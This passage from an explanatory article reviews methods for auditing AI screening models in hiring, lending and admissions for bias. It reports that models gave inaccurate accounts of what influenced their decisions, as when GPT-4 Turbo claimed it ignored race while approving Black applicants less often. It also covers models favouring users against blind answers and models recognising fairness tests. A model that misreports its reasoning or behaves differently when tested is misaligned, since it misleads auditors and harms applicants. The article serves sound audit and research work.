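The models often didn't use the tool. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen called it 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%. When told to say what they would have decided without knowing either, Qwen called it 8% of the time and GPT-4.1 35%. When told only not to discriminate, they almost never called it.

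The models also had trouble removing the attributes. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in the prompts it sent, but it left in gendered pronouns 33% of the time under the "ignore" instruction and 18% under the other instruction. Qwen left them in 78% and 65% of the time, respectively, and sometimes stated race or gender. Some prompts omitted the question, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation. Denise's résumé would probably be harder to redact, because the scenarios state race and sex explicitly, while in hers they can only be inferred from her surname, postcode and chess club.

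Christian and Mazor wrote the redacted prompts themselves to test whether the models would accept a blind answer. Both models "overwhelmingly deferred" to it. Their responses were closer to the blind ones than when they were given no instruction, and no longer significantly favoured any group. The researchers don't report how often the models overrode the blind answer in these scenarios.

They do report it for another experiment, in which the models took sides in a dispute between the user and someone else. GPT-4.1 accepted the blind answer 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the model sometimes favoured the user knowingly, since it had seen the blind answer. That may go too far, because an unrecognised preference could also affect how much weight the model gives to the blind answer. Either way, the log contains both answers,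 so an auditor can see each override.

### The propose-and-test loop

An auditor can query the fresh copy directly, without relying on the screening model to call a tool. The same approach can repair the edits in a self-audit:

1. The screening model proposes an edit that should reverse its decision.
2. The auditor submits the edited application several times, each time in a fresh context.
3. If the decision stays the same, the auditor enlarges the edit or asks for another. If the decision changes, the auditor makes the edit smaller.
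4. The auditor repeats steps 2 and 3 until no smaller version of the edit works.

Suppose again that Denise has eight years of experience and needs eleven, and the model proposes twenty-five. The auditor confirms that twenty-five works and then keeps halving the remaining range. Sixteen years works, twelve works, ten fails and eleven works. With four more tests, the auditor has replaced a nearly useless edit with the minimal one. This method is reliable only if extra experience never hurts an applicant. Otherwise, the auditor would have to test each value.

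Repeated runs matter even at a temperature of zero, where Christian and Mazor found that GPT-4.1's probabilities varied substantially between identical requests. They therefore averaged 50 calls for each prompt.

*Would this change your answer?* describes a similar automated system. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for an unexpected behaviour in another model and edits the prompt to find the cause. For each edit, the system collects up to 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. Each investigation takes 5 to 15 such experiments.

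In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14, and it picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time. In its reasoning, the model cited the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. A recruiter who uses a model to pick candidates from a list could run the same test by reordering the résumés. The researchers applied the system to chatbot conversations and simulated safety tests, not to screening.

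The loop catches edits that don't change the decision, reduces those that are larger than necessary, and makes chance reversals easier to recognise. The auditor finds the model's decision boundary by testing, so the method no longer depends on the model's ability to identify it.

But the loop can't test a change that nobody proposes. If the model always suggests more experience, the auditor will learn how much experience Denise needed but not whether her race affected the decision.

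The loop can also discard evidence of discrimination. Take the earlier formula, which gives two points per year of experience, half a point per test mark and three points for belonging to the favoured group. Denise has 57 points and needs 60. Suppose the model proposes ten years of experience instead of eight, a mark of 88 instead of 82, and membership of the favoured group. To shrink this edit, the auditor undoes one change at a time and keeps the others whenever Denise still passes:

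- If the auditor undoes the group change first, she has 64 points and passes. Undoing the higher mark leaves 61, and she still passes. The final edit is two more years of experience.
- If the auditor undoes the extra experience first, she has 63 points and passes. Undoing the higher mark leaves 60, and she still passes. The final edit is the group change.

Both final edits change the model's decision and neither can be made smaller, but only one reveals the discrimination. The auditor should therefore test any protected attribute in a proposed edit separately before shrinking the edit, and keep a record of every test.

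### Training a model to predict the effect of an edit

*Would this change your answer?* used the results of its system's experiments to train models to predict their own behaviour. Each training example showed a model its own response, described an edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the rate of a certain behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The correct answer came from the experiment. Qwen3-8B trained on about 37,000 of these questions, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

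On new questions, both trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the same conversations. The researchers also tested them on a different task. A user gave an opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, the model gave its own verdict, and the task was to predict whether that verdict would have changed without the user's opinion.

Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that the opinion had mattered. Afterwards, it gave that answer in 82% of the cases in which the opinion had mattered and 9% of those in which it hadn't. Qwen3.5-397B always answered before training that the opinion hadn't mattered, and afterwards it still identified only 11% of the cases in which it had. If a screening model behaved like Qwen3.5-397B, its answer that race made no difference would be almost no evidence that this was true.

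In a self-audit, the model has to come up with the edit, not just answer yes or no. The researchers also trained the models on a task closer to this, explaining a behaviour and listing the edits that would demonstrate its cause. The larger model became better at recognising the influence of a hint when asked why it had given an answer, with accuracy rising from 59% to 68%, but the smaller one didn't improve. On other behaviours, the explanations helped weak models predict what the trained model would do but misled strong ones, because the edits they described were specific, confidently stated and often wrong.

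The researchers then checked whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical data about Qwen's behaviour, then on identical data about Llama's. In both cases, the other model predicted the behaviour as well as the model itself did. If that holds for screening, an auditor could train a separate model on the screening model's past decisions instead of relying on the screening model's self-reports.

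### Do explanations keep up when the model changes?

Training changes a model, so a model that learns to explain its old decisions may end up describing a version of itself that no longer exists. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this by training Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if part of the prompt were missing. The training answers came from the model's original behaviour and stayed fixed. A second term in the training objective penalised the model for moving away from that behaviour:

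$$\mathcal{L} = \text{explanation error} + \lambda \, D_{KL}(\text{original behaviour} \,\|\, \text{current behaviour})$$

The model's behaviour still drifted somewhat, and its explanations mostly changed to match. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model gave the one that fitted its current behaviour 79% of the time on multiple-choice questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on whether it would refuse a request. Without the penalty ($\lambda = 0$), its behaviour drifted further and its explanations fitted the original model better. Before training, the model's explanations were right only 14% to 18% of the time, even with examples to follow.

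Explanations also continued to match the model's behavior when it was trained on other material at the same time, such as warm, empathetic dialogue that makes models more likely to agree with users. This could help an employer who adapts a screening model to its own records, if it trains the model to explain itself at the same time. Guo and colleagues did not test screening decisions, and each of their models learned to explain only one kind of influence.

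Unlike the swap between Qwen and Llama, this experiment suggests that models have an advantage in explaining themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, the trained model explained its own behaviour correctly about 88% of the time, while a fresh copy of the original Qwen, trained to explain that model, was correct 78.5% of the time. *Would this change your answer?* suggests that the advantage may take more training data to appear on a broader range of tasks. It is not yet clear whether a screening model would have this advantage.

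Training a model to report the influence of race faces another obstacle. Guo and colleagues warn that if removing a feature almost never changes the answer, the model learns to say that it never does. In the tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, at most 20% of the paired applications received opposite decisions, so a model could be right at least 80% of the time by always answering that the attribute made no difference. Developers would have to add many more of the rare cases in which the attribute changed the decision to the training data.

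### Training a model to disclose what influenced it

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted either a stray word or a hint, such as a teacher's opinion, into everyday reasoning questions and recorded whether Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-8B changed its answer. They balanced the data so that the insertion changed the answer in half of the examples, then compared two training methods.

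The first was supervised training, which taught the model to answer yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed its decision. For stray words, the correlation between its answers and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But when the trained models explained a decision in their own words, they still failed to mention the stray words that had influenced them.

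The second method, reinforcement learning, rewarded the explanation itself. With $M$ for whether the explanation mentioned the insertion and $I$ for whether the insertion had changed the decision, the reward was

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M = I \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model therefore received no reward for omitting a real influence or for mentioning one that had made no difference. After this training, the correlation between influence and mention was 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen.

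These results show that a model can detect an influence without disclosing it. If the same is true of screening models, better self-knowledge alone would not make a model tell an auditor that race had affected its decision.

Learning to disclose one kind of influence also transferred poorly to another. When Llama was trained only on stray words, its correlation on hints was just 0.18, and Qwen showed no similar transfer. A screening model trained to report the influence of an applicant's school might therefore still leave out that of her surname. Cheah and colleagues also recorded the influences only once, before training, so part of the improvement may come from changes in the models' decisions. They did not test hiring, lending or admissions.

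### Removing whatever the explanation left out

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that changes the decision to fit the explanation, without any training. The model first gives an answer and an explanation. A second model then lists the facts in the question that the explanation didn't credit and deletes them, and the first model answers again in a new context.

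If the explanation of Denise's rejection mentioned only her experience and qualifications, the second model would delete her surname, postcode and chess club, so the new decision couldn't depend on them. The method might also have helped Andre Thompson, the janitor whose loan application Claude rejected without mentioning his ethnicity, because the second decision would have been made without considering it.

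On multiple-choice questions with hints, the correlation between the factors that influenced the answers and those cited in the explanations rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma 4 12B. Results were less clear on a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes. Gemma improved from 0.62 to 0.82, but Qwen3.5-9B barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.79, and the margins of error were wide. Luo and colleagues illustrate the method with a nurse-hiring question but did not test it on screening decisions.

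Qwen3.5-9B often cited different facts as reasons each time it answered the same question. The method therefore deleted different facts on each run, which introduced about as many hidden influences as it removed. In screening, the model could also end up judging two applicants on different information. If it happened to cite Denise's degree but not another applicant's, only Denise's would count in the second round.

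The method also leaves in anything the model's explanation lists as a reason for the decision, including proxies. If the explanation lists Denise's commute as one reason for rejecting her, her postcode stays in.

An auditor could use the method to detect hidden influences as well as prevent them. If Denise's full application reliably fails but passes after the deletions, something the explanation left out probably affected the decision. The auditor could then restore the deleted facts one at a time to find out which ones affected it. This would extend the search beyond the edits the screening model proposes.

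### Reading the model's internal activations

Developers and some auditors can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. In *Would this change your answer?*, Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether an edit would change another model's behaviour, with or without tools for reading that model's activations. The tools were an activation oracle, which answers questions about the activations in ordinary language; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes them in words; and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them down into labelled features.

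The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edit that matters gets a higher rating than one that doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On 1,294 questions about Gemma 3 27B, the results were:

| What Opus could use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.814 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 |
| Conversation and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 |
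| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't benefit either, and Gemini did considerably worse with two of the three. The tools' outputs usually described both the feature the edit would alter and the behaviour in question, but seldom connected them. Of 479 edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder descriptions that Opus read stated the causal link for only three. In screening, such a tool might show that a model had represented both Denise's race and doubts about her, without showing whether one had caused the other.

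Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, used a hiring task to look for bias directly in a model's activations. They compared the model's activations on sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with those on sentences written as if by a beginner. The difference gave them a direction that represents expertise. They then used 111 résumés for an IT job, with names that signalled race and gender, and measured how far the model's activations for each applicant pointed in that direction.

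Gemma 2 2B normally accepted 50% of applicants, but it accepted 75% when the researchers pushed its activations along this direction towards expertise and 25% when they pushed them the other way. Fuentes and Mueller report that the expertise scores differed between demographic groups while hiring rates did not. They conclude that tests of behaviour can miss biases inside a model.

The evidence for this is mixed. In a separate experiment with career questions, expertise scores varied with race and gender according to the paper's text, but did not differ significantly according to the figure caption. For Llama 3 8B, rejected applicants often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the score is not a simple measure of how favourably the model treats someone. All three models were also small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

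An auditor could use internal differences between groups to choose which applicants to test, though even a clear difference would not show that the model had rejected anyone because of race. For example, if one group has lower expertise scores, the auditor could test more applicants from that group who are close to the decision boundary, where a small difference is most likely to change the outcome.

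### Why ask for a prediction if you can run the edit?

*Would this change your answer?* acknowledges that predicting the effect of an edit isn't useful in itself, because anyone who can query the model can make the edit and see what happens. The paper treats the task as practice for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test.

The objection is decisive for an auditor who has access to the screening model and wants to know whether a particular edit works. A prediction would be quicker than a series of tests, but even the trained models make too many mistakes for their predictions to replace the tests.

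Models can still help by suggesting which edits to try, but the suggestions don't have to come from the screening model. The researchers described four odd behaviours to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 without revealing their causes. For every behaviour, each model named the known cause among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. An auditor already knows to test race, sex and age, so suggestions are most useful for finding less obvious proxies, such as Denise's chess club.

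Denise can't query the employer's model, so she might find a prediction useful. But she couldn't check it, and the employer could run the edit and give her the actual result.

The employer may also have replaced the model since rejecting her. If it didn't keep the old version, nobody can re-run the decision. Asking the new model to explain wouldn't help, and the training that Guo and colleagues describe could make the problem worse, because the explanation would fit the new model's behaviour rather than the behaviour that led to her rejection. To keep the decision testable, the employer would have to save the model, its settings, the prompt and the application as they were at the time.

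## How correspondence audits test a screening model from outside

A correspondence audit compares a screening model's decisions on invented applications that differ in one signal, usually a name. It doesn't depend on anything the model writes about itself. Researchers developed the method to test human employers and have since applied it to language models in hiring, lending and university admissions. The results vary on which groups the models favour, and some audits find no difference between groups.

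### Testing employers with invented applicants

For a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, some with names common among white Americans and others with names common among Black Americans. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that the résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points over the 6.5% rate for those with Black names.

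The experiment isolates the effect of the name because the researchers controlled which résumé got which name. Among real applicants, race is correlated with schooling, neighbourhood and work history, so a difference in callbacks could come from any of them. The evidence comes from comparing total callbacks between the groups of names, since most résumés get no answer and a single unanswered one is no sign of discrimination.

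Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, sending about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Gao and colleagues give the gap within the same employer as 1.6 percentage points in favour of white names.

### Adapting the design to a language model

Unlike an employer, a model that judges each application in a fresh context can't detect that it has received the same résumé under different names, so the auditor can submit copies that differ only in the name.

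The auditor first needs base files, the applications to which names will be added. Gao and colleagues invented candidates for about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, following Kline's procedure for choosing schools, degrees and past employers. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) had language models write the base résumés and the altered versions. This makes it practical to repeat an audit whenever an employer updates its system.

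A model that rewrites a résumé may also change how qualified the applicant looks. Christian and Mazor found unintended changes of this kind in most of the DiscrimEval prompts. To limit this risk, Yashwant and colleagues first generate résumés with no sign of identity, then add one signal separately. If a language model will also judge the résumés, they recommend using one from a different family than the model that wrote them, because a model may prefer its own style.

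Auditors usually signal race and sex through names, and they use several names per group so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual name. If the model compares several applicants at once, the auditor also has to vary their order. Roy and colleagues gave models the same four résumés in all 24 possible orders.

Finally, the auditor should submit each application more than once. Gao and colleagues ran each one once at a temperature of zero and treated the answer as fixed, but Christian and Mazor found that GPT-4.1's probabilities varied even at that setting. Roy and colleagues made 20 calls per résumé. Random reversals in the model's decisions don't favour either group on average, but they make a real gap harder to detect.

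### McNemar's test and the number of pairs

Suppose an auditor submits each application under a white name and a Black name. If both versions pass or both fail, the name did not change the decision, so the comparison depends on the discordant pairs. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the white version passes and $c$ the number in which only the Black version passes. If the name has no systematic effect, the two counts should be about equal. McNemar's test measures how far apart they are:

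$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

The 1 is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. If the name had no effect, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) submitted 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to Google's Gemma 3 12B. The model approved only the white applicant in 12 pairs and only the Black applicant in 10. The test statistic is $(12-10-1)^2/22$, or about 0.05. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 83% of the time.

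The auditor also has to decide how many pairs to submit. Write $p_b$ and $p_c$ for the expected shares of pairs that favour each group. A standard approximation for the number of pairs that gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_b+p_c} + 0.84\sqrt{p_b+p_c-(p_b-p_c)^2}\right)^2}{(p_b-p_c)^2}$$

If 5% of pairs favour one group and 1% favour the other, this becomes

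$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.06} + 0.84\sqrt{0.0584}\right)^2}{0.04^2} \approx 292$$

Those 292 pairs would contain about 15 reversals in favour of one group and 3 in favour of the other.

Most gaps measured in recent models are much smaller than four points. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini passed only the white candidate in 1.6% of pairs and only the Black candidate in 2.2%. By the same formula, an auditor would need about 8,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that 0.6-point gap.

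### Fourteen hiring models from 2023 to 2026

Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models from eight developers. They told each model to act as a human-resources manager and decide, yes or no, whether a candidate should get a phone interview. For race, each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who had the same education, work history, age and sex. For sex, thirteen of the models judged 48,048 pairs.

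In the table, a positive gap favours white candidates or men, and a negative gap favours Black candidates or women. A dagger marks a gap whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

| Model | Released | Share of candidates passed | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | −0.35† | −5.80 |
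| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 52% | −0.16† | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03† |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | −0.16† | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
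| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14† | +0.11† |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

(The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.)

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white candidates and men. None of the later models significantly favoured either group, and most slightly favoured Black candidates and women. After correction for the number of models tested, the race gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast and the sex gap for Gemma 4 are no longer significant. The direction matches what Arcuschin and colleagues found with other résumés.

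Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training methods first turned a preference for white names into a preference for Black names, and later moved the models towards neutrality. OpenAI's three commercial models fit this pattern. The other developers' models don't show a steady move towards neutrality, since GLM-5.1, the newest of the fourteen, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black candidates. The evidence for the earlier preference for white names also comes from only one model.

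They also report that models favouring Black candidates tend to favour women, but this pattern depends on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The correlation between the race and gender gaps is about 0.3 across the thirteen models with both figures, and close to zero without GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Webster (2025) notes in *Fairness Is Not Enough* that, in an earlier audit, Gaebler and colleagues had models evaluate applications for teaching jobs and found moderate but robust differences. The models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates.

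### Mortgages

The largest gap in lending comes from an audit that stated the applicant's race outright. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, one for every combination of two races and three credit scores. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

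The model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants and recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Being Black had about the same effect on approval as a credit score 120 points lower. The approval gap was wider for riskier applicants, reaching 13.3 percentage points for those with a credit score of about 654. Seven other models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI showed similar patterns.

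Before the test, the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate when evaluating loan applications. It answered that it relied on objective criteria and did not take personal characteristics into account, so an auditor who accepted that answer would have missed the gap.

When the researchers added an instruction to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared and the interest-rate gap shrank by 60%. Christian and Mazor's experiments showed that equal rates don't mean the model is ignoring race.

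A lender would not normally give a model the applicant's race, so the researchers also tried indirect signals. In slides with the same title, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) compare the results for GPT-4 Turbo:

| Signal of race | Approval gap (points) | Interest-rate gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Name | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| City with many or few Black residents | 0.3, not significant | 0.06 |

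Tripathy and Buckmann also used names and found that Gemma 3's approval rates were practically equal, at 27.3% for white names and 27.1% for Black names. Of the 1,500 pairs, two more favoured the white applicant than the Black one, whereas a gap of 1.3 points would have meant about 20 more. Two other open models, Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, also treated the groups alike in this test.

### College admissions

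Nghiem and colleagues varied grades, test scores and family circumstances together across 30,000 invented applicants instead of using matched pairs, then used regression to separate the effects. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters made 4.8 million decisions for 60 colleges. The profiles contained no names, so the study tests signals of wealth but not of race.

All four models favoured disadvantaged applicants. When the prompt gave only a range for the college's acceptance rate, eligibility for a fee waiver multiplied the odds of admission by 1.9 to 5.9, depending on the model. Being the first in the family to attend college had a similar effect. But a richer ZIP code also raised the odds, by 3% to 8% for each fifth of the income scale. At the most selective colleges, Gemma 2 admitted 27% of the strongest applicants from the lowest fifth on a socioeconomic index, over four times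 its rate for equally strong applicants from the highest fifth.

The researchers also collected about 240,000 decisions with short justifications. According to the paper's summary, justifications amplified the preference for disadvantaged applicants, but the effects of fee waivers and first-generation status were generally smaller with justifications in the paper's regressions. In a sample of 60,000 justifications, 67% mentioned first-generation status and 44% mentioned fee waivers. These influences often appeared in the justifications, unlike the race and sex effects in Arcuschin's study, probably because hardship is a standard consideration in American admissions.

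Without justifications, Llama 3.1 rejected almost everyone. A paired test of such a model would produce almost no discordant pairs, which an auditor could mistake for fairness. Webster calls this the "illusion of neutrality". In his tests of eight AI platforms, several that seemed relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. He therefore argues that an audit should also check whether the system can screen applicants competently.

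### An audit of five newer models that found no gap

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, investigated whether audits disagree because auditors ask the question in different ways. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, Lukk (2026) found that models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some minorities when ranking appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, consumer credit and emergency medical triage.

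They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each field had 12 base files, and the researchers combined every file with 40 names signalling race and sex. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four at a time. The ranked lists came in four kinds:

- One application under four names, each signalling a different race.
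- One application repeated under names from the same group, with a different hobby or neighbourhood each time.
- Four applications of different quality under names signalling four races. The names rotated, so that each race appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position.
- Four applications of different quality under names from the same group, as a check for false alarms.

The researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants in three fields and three formats. None was significant after a correction for multiple tests. They also found no sign of the reversal that Lukk reported.

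How much we can conclude about fairness from this depends on how small a gap the audit could detect. The table gives the smallest gap it had an 80% chance of detecting.

| Format | Hiring | Lending | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 (points) | 0.064 | 0.042 | 0.026 |
| Ranking of four (places) | 0.251 at first, 0.074 with extra data | 0.132 | 0.232 |
| Yes or no (percentage points) | 0.47 | Not reported | Not reported |

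A result that isn't significant doesn't rule out a gap, so the researchers also tested whether any gap between Black and white names in hiring was smaller than those Lukk had published. They ruled out gaps larger than 0.084 rating points (Lukk reported 0.090) and 0.052 places in a ranking (Lukk reported 0.067). The ranking tests in lending and triage were not sensitive enough to rule out a penalty of the published size.

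They also planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings to check whether their analysis would find them. It estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero.

An audit can create a gap by accident, as happened in a side experiment with reworded instructions. A scheduling error assigned Black names to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the applications with white names. Black names then appeared to score 0.32 standard deviations below white names under one wording. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the apparent effect of the wording shrank to 0.01.

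### The effect of list position

In the rankings of different applications, candidates gained 0.11 places from being listed first. Measured in standard deviations, this was about twice the largest effect of any demographic signal, although the data aren't sufficient to establish that the true effect was larger.

Roy and colleagues found the opposite tendency. All four models they tested picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro even picked the weaker résumé more often than the stronger one when the weaker one came second. In lists of four, the strongest résumé did best when it was listed last. Because the direction varies between studies, an auditor can't apply a standard correction and has to rotate the order of the résumés.

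### Do models recognise the test?

A model that recognises a fairness test might behave better during the test than in real use. To measure recognition, Vohra and Ravikiran opened a new session, showed each model a request it had received earlier, and asked what the request was for. The model chose from a list of purposes in one version and answered in its own words in the other.

| Request | Chose "fairness test" from a list | Described a fairness or bias test in its own words |
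|---|---|---|
| One application, four races | 100% | 89% |
| One application, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, four races | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, one group | 74% | 5% |
| A single application | 10% to 96%, depending on the model | 0% |

The list evidently prompted the answer, because models chose "fairness test" for 74% of lists that compared no demographic groups. The free answers, which are the more cautious measure, suggest that models easily recognise an open side-by-side test but seldom a disguised one. Both figures are based on what a model says about a request afterwards, so they can't show whether it suspected a test while deciding.

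When the four applications differed only in names or only in hobbies, the models tied them every time, which was sensible because the instructions allowed ties. An open side-by-side test therefore can't reveal a preference, so Vohra and Ravikiran took all their ranking results from the disguised lists. Audits that submit one application at a time, like the one by Gao and colleagues, are probably less recognizable as tests.

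### Why some audits find gaps and others don't

Part of the disagreement is about statistical significance more than direction. On the five-point scale, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than white names in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending. Each result would be significant on its own, but neither remained significant after correction for 36 comparisons. The audit is therefore compatible with a small preference for Black applicants, which would match the results for most of the newer models tested by Gao and colleagues.

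The yes-or-no results are harder to reconcile. In hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran estimate that the acceptance rate was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black names, with an interval from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher. That interval excludes an average advantage of one point for Black names, which Gao and colleagues measured for Qwen3.5-397B, the only model in both audits. But Vohra and Ravikiran averaged over five models, so a one-point advantage in one model would add only 0.2 points to their average.

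The base files may also matter, because a name can reverse a decision only if the application is already close to the decision boundary, and few of the 12 hiring files may have been. Gao and colleagues used thousands of candidate-job combinations, so more of their applications were probably borderline.

An audit that records only yes-or-no answers can miss changes that a score would show. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. A new surname is therefore unlikely to change the model's answer, even if it affects the score.

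The strength of the signal also matters, as the mortgage results for stated race, names and cities show. In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) compared stated backgrounds with names in an adapted version of DiscrimEval. For GPT-4o in English, a stated African-American background raised the log-odds of a yes by 0.33 compared with a European-American one, while a name alone raised them by 0.16. However, a Moroccan name had more effect than a stated Moroccan background.

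Differences in whether the models reasoned in writing may explain some of the rest. Vohra and Ravikiran switched off written reasoning where they could. When they switched it on for two models, the advantage of Black names in hiring fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points. The models in Arcuschin's study reasoned in writing and still showed gaps of several points, so reasoning doesn't reliably remove them.

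Many individual decisions can also change even when the average gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b's race gap was only 0.16 points, but 11.7% of its pairs were discordant, with each group favored almost equally often. Some of those reversals may be random, and others may be real reactions to particular names that cancelled out in the average. In tests with Indian surnames, Roy and colleagues found no overall effect of caste on scores or shortlisting, but one model gave the same weakened résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy.

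### What invented applicants leave out

A name can suggest social class and nationality as well as race. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design can't separate a name's associations with class from those with race, so a model that penalised a name might be reacting to either. In mortgage lending, *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models show systematic bias, related to non-English names, in whom they perceive as foreign. A penalty for such a name could therefore reflect an assumption about nationality.

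A correspondence audit also covers only the attributes the auditor chose, unlike Arcuschin and colleagues' automated search. Gao and colleagues varied race and sex but kept age the same within each pair. On their evidence, Denise's race and sex would probably help her slightly or make no difference with most newer models. Her age of 56 might still count against her. Huijzer and Chen found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o favoured younger people, and in Bowen and colleagues' mortgage experiment, GPT-4 Turbo approved 70-year-olds 1.6 points less often than 30-year-olds.

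Most of these audits test a model alone with the researchers' own prompt, while an employer or lender uses a product that combines a model with other components. Bowen and colleagues do not expect lenders to use an unmodified model for mortgages and present their experiment as a test case. In the kind of hiring system that Yashwant and colleagues reproduced, one component extracts facts from a résumé and another ranks candidates by how closely they match the job description. Bias could enter at either stage, or a later rule could remove it.

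Yashwant and colleagues ran 100 base candidates for five jobs through such a system, each in one neutral version and nine versions with a demographic signal. The signals hardly changed candidates' scores or who made the shortlist, but results were borderline for how far candidates moved within the ranking and for the ranking's quality. One of these borderline results was for the neutral version, so a demographic signal can't have caused it.

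Auditing a lender's actual loans can reveal problems that matched applications miss. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) compared profitability across groups for about 80,000 personal loans from a US fintech company. The company's underwriting model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated it for Black borrowers, so women paid relatively more for their loans and Black borrowers relatively less. The model did not receive race or sex, so switching either on a test application would not have changed its output.

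### Re-scoring each real applicant

Even a well-designed correspondence audit can't tell Denise whether her own application suffered. For that, the auditor can apply the same comparison to real applications. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, published in August 2026, does this with the substitution described earlier, which neutralises protected attributes and their known proxies. If $x$ is the application, $x^*$ the neutralised version and $s$ the model's score, the shift is

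$$\Delta(x) = s(x) - s(x^*)$$

A negative shift means the neutralised features lowered the applicant's score. The method flags the case if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. It ranks flagged cases by the size of the shift so human reviewers can start with the largest.

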